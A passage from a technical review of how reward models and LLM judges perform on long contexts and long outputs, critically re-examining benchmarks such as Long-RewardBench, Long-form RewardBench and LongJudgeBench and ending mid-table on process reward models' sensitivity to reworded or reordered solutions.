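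The second method fine-tunes the grader on preference data that the team padded or cut to the target length. A grader trained only on long inputs may lose some of its earlier skill on short ones. Cutting a context can also remove the passage that justified the label. Both are plausible reasons for the drop on RewardBench, but the team did not test them separately.

### The LongRM recipe

Tang and colleagues needed training examples with reliable verdicts on very long contexts, which even strong models often fail to produce. Their solution was to obtain each verdict on a short context and lengthen the context afterwards:

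1. Weaker models answer questions about a long text, producing responses of varying quality.
2. The team identifies the critical chunks, which are the passages needed to judge a response, and discards the rest.
3. A strong model judges the responses using the critical chunks, the question and a correct answer.
4. The team pads the critical chunks back to the target length with the discarded text and keeps the verdict.

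Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the grader to produce the same verdict from the full context. The training mixture includes short examples to preserve the grader's existing ability.

Kumar and colleagues provide some independent support for judging on selected passages. In their tests, a judge given the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only two to five points.

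The method suits questions whose answer lies in a few passages. It teaches less about judging a summary of a whole document, where any part of the text may matter. The recipe's summarisation examples avoid this difficulty, because each summary covers only one marked passage and the grader is told to ignore everything else.

The second stage trains the grader to give explanations that match its verdicts. Several strong models score each response separately and explain their scores. The explanation behind the score with the most agreement becomes the good example, and explanations behind scores with little agreement become bad ones. The training loss is:

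loss = −log sigmoid(β · (L(good) − L(bad)) − γ)

L(good) is the average log-probability per token that the grader assigns to the good example, and L(bad) is the equivalent figure for two bad ones. Using the total log-probability instead would penalise longer explanations, because the total falls with every added token. The loss shrinks as L(good) rises relative to L(bad), and γ sets the target margin between them.

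The main text of the paper gives β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, but its table of settings gives β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5. With the values in the text, each token of the good example would need to be about 150 times as probable as each token of the bad ones just to bring the expression inside the sigmoid to zero. With the values in the table, it would need to be only 1.2 times as probable, which is much more realistic.

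Each grader took at most 36 hours to train on eight A100 chips. The overall scores on Long-RewardBench rose as follows:

| Grader | Before training | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3% | 38.6% | 43.9% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5% | 38.6% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0% | 35.7% | 40.5% |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 36.1% | 37.8% |

Con-J's accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, going from 84.4% to 84.3%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. On the long pairs, most of the gain came at lengths where the graders had been scoring far below chance:

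| Grader, before → after | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% → 65.4% | 55.0% → 55.4% | 27.4% → 54.8% | 16.8% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 52.6% | 0.8% → 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% → 60.3% | 48.2% → 51.8% | 34.9% → 55.5% | 23.4% → 53.3% | 44.8% → 64.7% | 25.2% → 87.0% |

Training did not improve Con-J's score at 4K or 8K. It doubled the score at 16K, but only to 54.8%, so much of that gain may come from valid verdicts that are little better than guesses. The results at 128K are more impressive, since replacing invalid verdicts with guesses would not be enough to raise scores to 73.9% or 87.0%.

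### How far above chance

According to the paper, chance on the full benchmark is 37.5%. Qwen3-8B and Con-J score about six points above chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 40.9%, only 3.4 points above.

Even this small lead depends on how the team scored the rankings. Random guessing scores 37.5% if a ranking counts only when the whole order is right, which happens 50% of the time with two responses, 16.7% with three and 4.2% with four. But the paper's appendix defines the score as the share of responses in the correct position. Guessing would then score 50%, 33.3% and 25%, and 43.4% on the full benchmark, almost the same as the two best LongRM graders.

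The published figures suggest that the team gave partial credit. If each of the 300 three-response rankings were marked only right or wrong, every score would be a multiple of a third of a percentage point, but Con-J's score after training is 23.9%, which is not such a multiple.

Weighted by the number of cases, the trained Qwen3-8B is right on about 61% of pairs and the trained Con-J on about 59%, up from 41% and 40% before training. Both trained models are well above chance on pairs. However, in rankings of two responses, where chance is 50% under either rule, they score only 38.3% and 37.3%. Invalid replies or tied scores could account for this.

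Without any long-context training from the team, the classifier reward models Skywork-Reward-V2 and GRM-Llama3-8B scored 50.1% and 47.6% overall, higher than every generative grader in the comparison, including those trained with the LongRM recipe. Skywork-Reward-V2 was right on about 72% of pairs. Training it on the team's data raised its overall score to 52.4%, but its accuracy on pairs stayed at about 72%.

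These results make it hard to argue that reward models in general can't judge long contexts. Skywork-Reward-V2 was right on only 41% of the two-response rankings, where guessing would get about 50%. It is a classifier, so formatting errors can't explain the low score, and some of the benchmark's labels for those rankings may be unreliable.

Tang and colleagues also used their trained graders to choose training data. For each of 4,000 prompts, a grader picked the better of two responses, and they then trained the generator on the chosen responses. Llama-3.1-8B's average on LongBench-E, a test of long-context tasks, rose from 34.97 to 35.90 with the trained Con-J but fell to 34.56 with the original Con-J. For Qwen3-8B, the trained grader raised the average by only 0.2 points.

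### Judges of 2026

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench. The judges included general language models and decision models, such as Jev and d1-ultra, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers in a single pass without writing text. The table compares accuracy on these pairs with accuracy on JudgeBench, where the inputs are short.

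| Judge | JudgeBench | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | All 243 long-context pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 71.8% |
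| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 70.8% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 76.3% | 66.1% | 39.6% | 19.5% | 45.9% |

GPT-5.6's accuracy shows no clear decline with length. With reasoning, it was four points lower at 32K than at 4K, but those groups have only 41 and 59 pairs, so the difference is well within the margin of error. The totals also imply that the model was right on 24 of the 27 pairs longer than 64K.

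Accuracy on short answers was a poor guide to accuracy on long contexts. Opus 5.5 was the best judge on JudgeBench but scored about 10 points below GPT-5.6 on the long contexts. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by almost nine points on JudgeBench but by little more than one on the long contexts. This may be because finding the relevant passage is harder than reasoning about it, or because the automatic labels are sometimes wrong, which would limit even a perfect judge's score.

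Invalid verdicts also remain a problem. d1-ultra, which has a 32K context window, failed to answer 92 of the 243 pairs. It was right on about 74% of the pairs it did answer, though these were mostly shorter. Jev answered longer inputs, but Subramanian found that even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

Long-RewardBench's labels only record which response is better. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can identify what is wrong with a model's reasoning about a long context. Its benchmark has over 100,000 instances from medicine, law and academic review, labeled for violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, bias and fairness, groundedness (whether the context supports a claim), helpfulness and harmlessness.

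Zhao and colleagues report that leading judges struggled to find subtle reasoning errors. They then used reinforcement learning to train Judge-R1, which searches for evidence over several turns before it gives a verdict. It beat judges that answered in one turn across all three fields and all six principles. That comparison alone doesn't separate the benefit of searching from that of training.

### Avoiding the long check

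Some developers avoid using judges on long contexts during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that judges become less reliable as the context gets longer. Beam's developers therefore created tasks from databases, where a program can compute the correct answer and identify the facts behind it. They turned those facts into documents, added distracting material, and had a program check the model's answers. For longer responses, they still used a judge, which had to check every claim against the source.

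*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models via On-Policy Optimization* (2026) instead gives the judge the question, the response and a correct reference answer, without the long document, so the judge only has to decide whether two short answers agree. This works when a question has one right answer, but Kumar and colleagues found that a reference can make judging worse when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, showing the judge a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article.

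## Long reports, essays and solutions, 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 test graders on long outputs instead of long contexts. Long-form RewardBench (Huang et al., March) has answers of about 3,000 tokens, and LongJudgeBench (Chen et al., June) has documents that average more than 9,000. Graders make many mistakes on both, but only Huang et al. ran a controlled experiment to test whether length is the cause.

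### Long-form RewardBench

Huang and colleagues took instructions from existing datasets and had more than 15 models answer them. For most instructions, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria with weights adding up to 10 and scored each answer against them. The team then picked a preferred answer and three that had scored lower, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred that answer to each of the other three. In the reasoning subset, they labeled answers by whether the final result was correct.

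The paper lists scores for 22 graders. The last column shows the range of their accuracy on each subset.

| Subset | Better answers (mean tokens) | Worse answers (mean tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 46.5–87.5% |
| Answers based on retrieved text | 995 | 640 | 57.3–77.5% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 59.1–81.2% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 56.9–83.1% |
| Reasoning (pairs) | 6,182 | 5,878 | 65.3–90.2% |

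Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a small classifier reward model, had the best overall score, 74.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4%. Guessing would score about 32%, because most subsets involve picking the best of four responses.

The winner's lead depends on its unusually high question-answering score. Two Skywork-V2 models scored 87.5% and 85.9% on that subset, while none of the other 20 graders scored above 61.1%. If the winner had scored 58% there, like GPT-4.1, its overall score would have been about 71%. The paper's subset sizes also add up to roughly 1,580, not the stated total of 1,816. A difference of a point or two between graders is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

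Accuracy did not fall from subset to subset as answers got longer. The other 20 graders were all least accurate on question answering, where answers are about half as long as in the writing subset.

### How large is the drop from short answers?

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models perform significantly worse on long outputs than on general text. Their own table allows a check, because it includes many of the same graders' scores on two benchmarks with short answers. These are the averages for the 16 graders with scores on all three:

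| Benchmark | Mean output length (tokens) | Format | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 195 | pairs | 89.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 312 | mostly best-of-4 | 70.5% |
| Long-form RewardBench | about 3,000 | best-of-4, pairs for reasoning | 69.2% |

The graders' scores fall 20 points from the first benchmark to the last, but 19 points of that drop occur between the two benchmarks with short answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also reports a drop of about 20 points from the original RewardBench.

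Part of that drop comes from having graders pick the best of four answers, where the original *RewardBench* (2024) had them pick the better of two. If a grader is right on 89.3% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will rank the best answer above all three others only 0.893³ = 71% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a grader that undervalues a good answer may rank it below all three others, so the format alone probably lowers scores by less than this. Malik and colleagues also collected new prompts and added difficult tasks, such as checking that an answer avoids the letter "u".

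Similar averages don't prove that length is harmless, because easy comparisons could hide a loss of accuracy due to length. Many of these comparisons may have been fairly easy, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had to confirm every one outside the reasoning subset and the worse answers came mostly from smaller models.

How much Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B lost on long outputs also depends on which of its reported RewardBench 2 scores is right. Huang and colleagues list 74.5%, which makes the loss three points, but Malik and colleagues report 84.1%, which makes it almost 13.

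The reasoning subset is better evidence of a decline. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter classifier, picked the right answer out of four on 69.9% of the short mathematics problems in RewardBench 2. Its accuracy on pairs of those answers must be at least as high, because picking the right one of four means scoring it above each of the other three. On pairs of long solutions, it was right only 69.2% of the time. But some of the long solutions are to olympiad problems, so the mathematics was probably harder too.

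Most classifiers scored around 70% on this subset, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other five generative models scored between 70.3% and 80.1%. In Malik and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.2% on short mathematics, against 74.9% for Claude Opus 4. Gemini may be better at mathematics regardless of solution length.

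### Choosing an answer or scoring each one

The generative models' results above come from prompts that contained all the answers and asked for the best one. When Huang and colleagues had the models score each answer separately, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 40.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 69.2% to 36.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main cause was ties, which classifiers rarely produce because their scores have many decimal places.

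Claude Opus 4 may be an exception. The paper reports its overall score with separate scoring as 58.9%, but its lowest subset score is 66.4%, and an average can't be lower than every score in it. On chat, it did better with separate scoring (82.5%) than when choosing from the full set (75.4%).

### Labels from other judges

Chen and colleagues worry that Long-form RewardBench favours graders that share its labelling models' biases. GPT-4o came last of the 22 listed graders, although such a bias should have helped it. On the four subsets it had helped to label, it picked the labelled answer only 46.5% to 59.6% of the time. GPT-4o evidently chooses different answers when it scores them against detailed criteria than when it simply picks the best. At least one of these methods must be unreliable, and the benchmark uses the first to determine the correct answer.

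Scores on creative writing can depend heavily on the choice of labels and answers. Classifiers scored between 65.3% and 83.1% on Huang and colleagues' writing subset, where guessing gives 25%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), classifiers averaged 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench, where guessing gives 50%. People labelled that benchmark, and its developers removed differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length so that the answers differed only in creativity, style and emotional effect.

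Responses in LongJudgeBench's sample of WritingPreferenceBench average about 3,500 tokens, and those in Huang and colleagues' writing subset average 2,000 to 3,000, so length is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On Huang and colleagues' subset, a classifier can succeed by picking the more detailed answer or the one written by a stronger model. Generative reward models averaged 81.8% on WritingPreferenceBench, so some graders can judge long creative texts.

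### Planting errors in long answers

Huang and colleagues built a second test to separate the effect of length from everything else that changes with it. They took 100 non-reasoning instructions from the benchmark and had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two versions of each answer, one with a false statement or harmful phrase inserted and the other with a similar but correct or harmless passage in the same place. The versions differed only in that passage, so it was the only reason one was better than the other. This produced 7,200 pairs.

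The matched insertion matters because an added sentence, true or false, can interrupt a text. If only the worse version had contained one, a grader could have identified that version by looking for the interruption.

The team tested GPT-4o and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a classifier. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as answers got longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than near the beginning or end, as in the lost-in-the-middle effect. The classifier's accuracy depended much less on length, but it was better at catching errors near the end.

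Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned this from its training pairs. Both texts in a pair begin with the same instruction, so all the differences come later. The classifier's design might also contribute, since it computes the score from the last token, where its attention may give more weight to recent text. Either way, a false claim in a report's opening summary could lower the score less than the same claim in its closing paragraph.

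The test was meant to keep errors equally common at every length, and according to the paper, one error is inserted per 1,000 tokens. If an 8,000-token answer does contain eight errors, GPT-4o's decline can't be explained by errors becoming rarer. The decline would even be surprising, because a judge with a 30% chance of noticing each error independently would notice at least one of the eight 94% of the time.

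But each pair may contain only one error. Two kinds of error, 100 instructions and 1 + 2 + … + 8 insertions multiply to exactly 7,200, the number of pairs there would be if every insertion formed its own pair. An 8,000-token answer would then supply eight pairs with one error each. This would also explain how the team could sort results by the error's position, which would be difficult with eight errors in one text. If so, the longest answers contain one error in eight times as much text as the shortest, and GPT-4o's decline could be a failure to find that error.

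Length would still be the only difference between the groups, and a long report with one wrong figure is a realistic case. The remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is that errors are rare in a long text, checking a report section by section should help, because an error makes up a larger share of a short section.

The comparison between the two graders is harder to interpret. If GPT-4o chose between the two versions in one prompt, as it did in the main benchmark, it read up to 16,000 tokens at a time, while the classifier read at most 8,000. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and testing one model of each type can't establish how classifiers and generative models differ in general.

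### Training on longer answers

Huang and colleagues next examined whether graders need long training examples. They had a model write instructions that existing texts could have answered, a method called instruction back-translation. They then generated and labelled answers much as they had for the benchmark, to produce 30,000 preference pairs. They split the pairs into four groups by length, trained classifiers and generative reward models on each group, and tested them on Long-form RewardBench.

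The classifiers scored about the same whichever group they were trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer answers, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama.

This is useful evidence that a classifier trained on short pairs can still rank answers of about 3,000 tokens, but it doesn't show that the classifier judges them well. The same procedure labelled the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned GPT-4o's and Gemini's preferences, which may be just as visible in short answers. The longer groups may also have contained different topics or clearer differences in quality, either of which could have helped the generative models.

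### LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues wanted labels from people. They combined six datasets, five of which already existed, into 1,944 test instances:

- **DR-Bench** has 200 research reports in Chinese, which three experts scored for coverage, insight, readability and how well they followed the instructions.
- **RealDR**, the team's own dataset, has 640 reports in Chinese or English, which at least two annotators scored for structure, presentation and bias.
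- **SurGE** has 164 surveys of computer science topics. Two experts ranked the four surveys on each topic, once for structure and once for content.
- **WP-Bench** is the sample of creative writing from WritingPreferenceBench.
- **Verify** has 316 long solutions, labelled by whether they agree with a known answer.
- **MA** has pairs of medical reviews, which eight annotators with medical training compared for insight.

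RealDR's annotators assessed the documents' quality but did not check every fact. An LLM judge that correctly marked down a well-organised report for a factual error could therefore disagree with the annotators' label.

The team tested eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning as two. Each judge worked with no aid, a rubric, a reference, or both a rubric and a reference. A reference could be a correct answer, an expert's report or other evidence. The table shows the judges' average accuracy.

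| Dataset | Mean length (tokens) | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | 3,053 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| WP-Bench | 3,509 | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| MA | 4,764 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| RealDR | 10,131 | 40.5% | 47.8% | 40.9% | 46.5% |
| DR-Bench | 18,013 | 54.5% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| SurGE, structure | 28,758 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
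| SurGE, content | 28,758 | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Average of available results | 9,250 | 53.1% | 55.7% | 58.4% | 57.8% |

The best of the 32 combinations, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.2%. Only 12 exceeded 60%, and the mean was 56.3%. Chen and colleagues call this only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50%.

### Ties and the chance level

That comparison understates how well some of the judges did. On DR-Bench and RealDR, a judge scores each report separately, and Chen and colleagues then check whether its scores rank each pair of reports in the same order as the experts' scores. They exclude pairs that the experts tied but count the judge's ties as errors. A judge that gave random whole marks from 0 to 10 would tie on one pair in eleven and score 45%. If it chose randomly from only 7, 8 and 9, it would tie on a third and score 33%. So the 40.5% on RealDR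 doesn't mean the judges did worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues also report a rank correlation, Kendall's τ_b, which treats ties differently:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_judge)(C + D + T_expert))

C is the number of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T_judge is the number of pairs that only the judge tied, and T_expert is the number that only the experts tied. A judge that guesses gets about zero, however often it ties. On RealDR, the unaided judges averaged 0.25, so their scores carried some information about quality.

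Rubrics look even less helpful when measured by correlation instead of accuracy. On DR-Bench, they raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 70.8%, the largest gain from rubrics on any dataset, but the average correlation was 0.42 both with and without them. If the experts rarely tied, the judges without rubrics must have tied on about a quarter of the pairs and been right on about three-quarters of the rest. With rubrics, they hardly ever tied and were right on about 71%. The rubrics apparently made the judges give finer scores without making them better at telling good reports from bad ones. On RealDR, rubrics raised accuracy by seven points but lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22.

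Breaking ties is still useful to someone who has to choose between two reports, but it may be of little use to a developer who only wants to know whether one system's reports are better on average.

### When references help

References raised the average from 52.4% to 58.4%, excluding creative writing, for which there were no suitable references. With creative writing included, the average without references was 53.1%.

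About three-quarters of that gain comes from Verify, where each question has a known answer and accuracy rose by 27 points. References added less than two points on average across the other five comparisons. They raised accuracy on research reports and the structure of surveys, but lowered it on the surveys' content and the medical reviews. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that a reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable.

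*RAVEL* (2026) reports a larger benefit for writing. The researchers had 36 people with writing backgrounds rate texts from nine models on 200 instructions, then tested whether a judge could order pairs of these texts correctly. They removed the judge's aids one at a time and found that a high-quality reference text helped most, with a gain of 36% on texts the models had written entirely themselves. The reference may have shown the judge what a good response looks like in a way that a list of criteria can't.

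When judges assessed the structure of surveys, references and rubrics each raised accuracy by more than six points, but using both lowered it by almost six. The four surveys on a topic total 115,000 tokens on average, before anything else is added to the prompt. Some prompts in LongJudgeBench exceeded the judge's context window.

Some judges disagreed with the experts systematically. When GPT-5.2 used a rubric to rank surveys by content, its rankings had a correlation of −0.31 with the experts'. Yet it was the best unaided judge on Verify, at 70.9%, so it wasn't weak in general. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's average on RealDR from 37.0% to 45.8%, but lowered its average over all tasks from 57.5% to 52.4%.

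### Coverage mistaken for an answer

A judge can miss a long report's failure to address the main difficulty in a question, as one of Chen and colleagues' examples shows. A chemist asked how to simulate an external electric field in the program Gaussian for a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain. This was difficult because the direction of the field depends on the orientation. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences dealt with the orientation. Most of the rest covered Gaussian's syntax, another program called VASP and other general topics. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave the answer 9.26 out of 10, whereas the human score was 5.87.

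In another case, a user asked about Streamable HTTP, a method for sending data between programs. The 14,000-token answer was mostly about a different streaming method. Qwen3-Max treated the two methods as the same and scored the answer 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

These gaps of more than three points don't by themselves prove that the judge ranked the answers wrongly, because it may have scored all of them too high. The explanations are more informative. In the chemistry case, length contributed directly, because the answer had enough sound general material to hide the missing part. Confusing two streaming methods could just as easily happen with a 200-token answer.

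Judges also showed position bias. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts in each creative-writing pair, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times in 78.7% of pairs, and Kimi-K2.6 did so in 10.6%. A judge that always picks the first text scores exactly 50% when the results for both orders are averaged, so the average doesn't show that it ignores what the texts say.

Running both orders also shows which verdicts are more reliable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.4% on the creative pairs, but its two verdicts contradicted each other on 62% of them. If it returned no ties or invalid verdicts, it was right in exactly one order on each of those pairs, so it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs it judged consistently. A developer could keep the consistent verdicts and send the other pairs to a person.

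### How far experts agree

A judge can't be expected to match labels on which experts disagree. On DR-Bench, agreement between experts was 68.4%, and judges with rubrics matched the experts' average scores on 70.8% of pairs. The figures may not be strictly comparable, and an average of several experts is easier to match than any one of them. Still, these judges appear to be close to the highest agreement possible with these labels.

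*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human annotators on reports about computer science questions. Five annotators, most with doctorates, ranked the reports in sets of three, taking 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two annotators saw each set, and they gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the human verdicts on 51.6% of pairs, and on 62.4% of the pairs where the annotators agreed.

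Many of the disagreements were small. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one annotator saw a tie and the other a winner. Giving half credit for these cases raises human agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. Agreement was also substantially higher for three systems of clearly different quality than for all six, several of which were about equally good. Accuracy on two benchmarks of long reports can therefore differ because one compares systems that are closer in quality.

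*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a smaller test with ten pairs of automated research reports and five experts per pair. A GPT-5.5 judge matched 68% of the experts' individual verdicts, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80% because there were so few pairs.

In Hwang and colleagues' study, the judge and the experts agreed more often on narrower questions. When they assessed the same claims, they agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation was relevant and 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. These questions require less reading and depend less on taste than choosing the better of two reports. A grader that answers them well may still prefer a different report than a given reader would, because the experts differed among themselves in how much weight they gave to relevance, coverage and citations.

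### Does length itself cause the errors?

Chen and colleagues tested whether length affects judges' accuracy by sorting each dataset into four equal groups, from the shortest outputs to the longest. They used four of the stronger judges and gave them no rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDR, SurGE and Verify. On DR-Bench, it peaked in the second group. On creative writing, some judges did better with longer texts, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern. They conclude that the relationship between length and accuracy depends on the dataset.

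The lack of a trend is weak evidence in some cases. There are only 90 pairs of medical reviews, or about 22 in each group, so one judge's accuracy in one group has a standard error of about ten points, and only a very large effect would be visible.

The declines are also hard to interpret, because pairs of different lengths compare different kinds of texts. In SurGE, the clearest example, each topic has four surveys: one by a person, two by elaborate automated systems and one by a simple baseline. The baseline's surveys average 2,156 tokens, the human ones 23,419, and those of each elaborate system more than 42,000. Chen and colleagues measure a pair's length as the average length of its two texts, so pairs that include the baseline average 13,000 to 25,000 tokens, and all the others average 33,000 to 45,000.

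The two shorter groups must consist largely of comparisons with the baseline, which were easy if the baseline's surveys were usually the worst, as its design suggests. The longest group consists largely of comparisons between the two automated systems, which may have been close in quality. Accuracy would then fall from the first group to the last even if length had no effect on the judge. A judge that preferred longer texts would produce the same pattern, because it would reject the baseline's short surveys but have little basis for choosing between two long ones.

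The other two declines have similar problems. In Verify, as in DeltaBench, the longest outputs probably come from the hardest problems. In RealDR, four systems answered four differently worded versions of each prompt, and both the system and the wording could affect an answer's length and quality.

Comparing whole datasets doesn't show accuracy declining with length either. Without aids, the judges averaged 54.9% on solutions of about 3,000 tokens and 54.5% on research reports of 18,000. The type of task and the available aids mattered more. A reference answer raised accuracy on the same solutions to 81.7%. On creative texts of similar length, the judges stayed below 58%.

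The planted-error test avoids these problems because each pair differs only in the planted passage and the same instructions are used at every length. It also avoids most of Chen and colleagues' objection to LLM labels, because the experimenters planted the errors and so knew which version was worse. However, GPT-4o wrote the false statements, and some of them might not have been clearly false. The objection applies fully to the main leaderboard and the training-length experiment, where the labels depend on two models' judgments.

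Increasing the length from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens probably did cause GPT-4o to miss more errors. The classifier's steadier results show that this isn't inevitable. But a reader can recognise a planted false sentence from a short passage. The chemistry report contained no such sentence, and its main fault was how little it said about the user's question. To measure how length affects a judge's ability to notice that kind of fault, researchers would need short and long reports with the same omission, and experts to confirm that the added material made the long reports neither better nor worse than the short ones.

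## Unfamiliar formats and newer generators, 2025–2026

An output of ordinary length can still differ from a grader's training data. It may divide the work into different steps, use different formatting, mix languages, or come from a newer generator. As with length bias, content-controlled tests can isolate the effect of form by changing the form while keeping correctness fixed.

### The same solution in different steps

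Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on PRMs in *EST-PRM*. They had Llama-3-70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. In half of the solutions, the same model then introduced an error near the middle and carried it through the later steps to a wrong answer. The team removed unusable solutions and labelled the remaining 4,687 by their final answers.

They altered the solutions in three ways. Suppose the steps are a = 2 × 3 = 6, b = 5 − 1 = 4, and a + b = 10:

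- Adding steps inserts restatements, such as "Let me restate: a is now defined", and leaves the original steps whole.
- Reordering puts b before a. The sum has to stay last because it uses both values.
- Adding confidence markers puts a phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition" in front of each step.

The researchers measured score drift separately from loss of correctness signal. Drift is the change in scores, including the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%. Loss of signal is the fall in the correlation between score and correctness. If a PRM adds 0.1 to every score, the correlation and ranking stay the same, though more wrong solutions will clear a fixed pass mark. If it raises some scores and lowers others at random, the average may not change, but the ranking gets worse.

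The table shows the correlation between score and correctness. The percentages are the shares of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

| Grader | Original | Steps added | Steps reordered | Confidence markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.38 | 0.25 (22.4%) | 0.23 (32.8%) | 0.37 (6.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 0.35 (47.6%) | 0.40 (21.5%) | 0.42 (13.9%) |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.41 | 0.36 (11.8%) | 0.30 (30.2%) | 0.39 (9.5%) |
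| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 (38.8%) | 0.35 (15.1%) | 0.39 (8.1%) |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.10 | 0.16 (1.9%) | 0.11 (1.4%) | 0.10 (2.8%) |
| Llama-3-8B as LLM judge | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Reordering was the most damaging change for Math-Shepherd, which lost 40% of its correlation, and for Skywork. Adding steps was the most damaging for Qwen and DeepSeek. Confidence markers had little effect on any of them. RLHFlow's correlation started too low for its changes to mean much. Adding restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.128, but inserting neutral filler lowered it by only 0.012, so extra text alone doesn't explain the larger loss.

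### How averaging raises a score

The team scored every solution by the mean of its step scores, and this choice can explain part of the result for added steps. If k original steps average r and m inserted steps average s, the score changes by:

m / (k + m) × (s − r)

Suppose a PRM correctly scores the first four steps of a wrong solution 1 and the fifth 0, for a mean of 0.8. Adding five accurate restatements, each scored 1, raises the mean to 0.9, an increase of 12.5%. Although the PRM has judged every step correctly, the wrong solution's mean is now closer to the 1 that a correct solution gets.

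Something like this may explain Qwen's 47.6%. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so a solution that scores above 0.91 can't gain more than 10%. The large increases must therefore have gone to solutions with lower scores, probably including many of the wrong ones. Using the lowest step score instead of the average would prevent this, provided the PRM scored the restatements well, so the averaging may be as much at fault as the PRM.

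The mean covers the same steps before and after reordering, so averaging can't explain the effect, and the PRM must have scored some steps differently in their new positions. Shihab and colleagues describe reordering as raising Math-Shepherd's scores for wrong solutions and leaving those for correct solutions about the same, which directly reduces the difference between the two. This doesn't fit their model, which treats the effect as random noise unrelated to correctness that would weaken the correlation by making scores more variable.

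Reordering made some solutions worse. Annotators checked 500 altered solutions and rejected 11.3% of the reordered ones, usually because a step no longer followed from those before it. The team removed the invalid cases it found, but the unchecked solutions probably include more. Two of the three reordering rules also moved the step with the PRM's highest score to the front or back, which may have a larger effect than ordinary variation in order.

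The LLM judge was the steadiest grader. Its correlation was initially lower than that of four of the five PRMs, but after reordering it was higher than Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's. Shihab and colleagues combined the judge with Math-Shepherd by taking the lower of the two scores. This flagged 34% of reordered solutions and 19% of those with added steps, with false alarm rates of 5% to 6%. However, the rule compares the altered solution's score with the original's, and a new solution has no original to compare it with.

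### Rewording and corrupted logic

Changing the wording within steps has much less effect. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench. Four kinds of edit kept the reasoning intact, and four damaged it or its connection to the question. They tested two PRMs, using the last step's score from a Skywork model and the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

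| Edit | Mean change, Qwen | Mean change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
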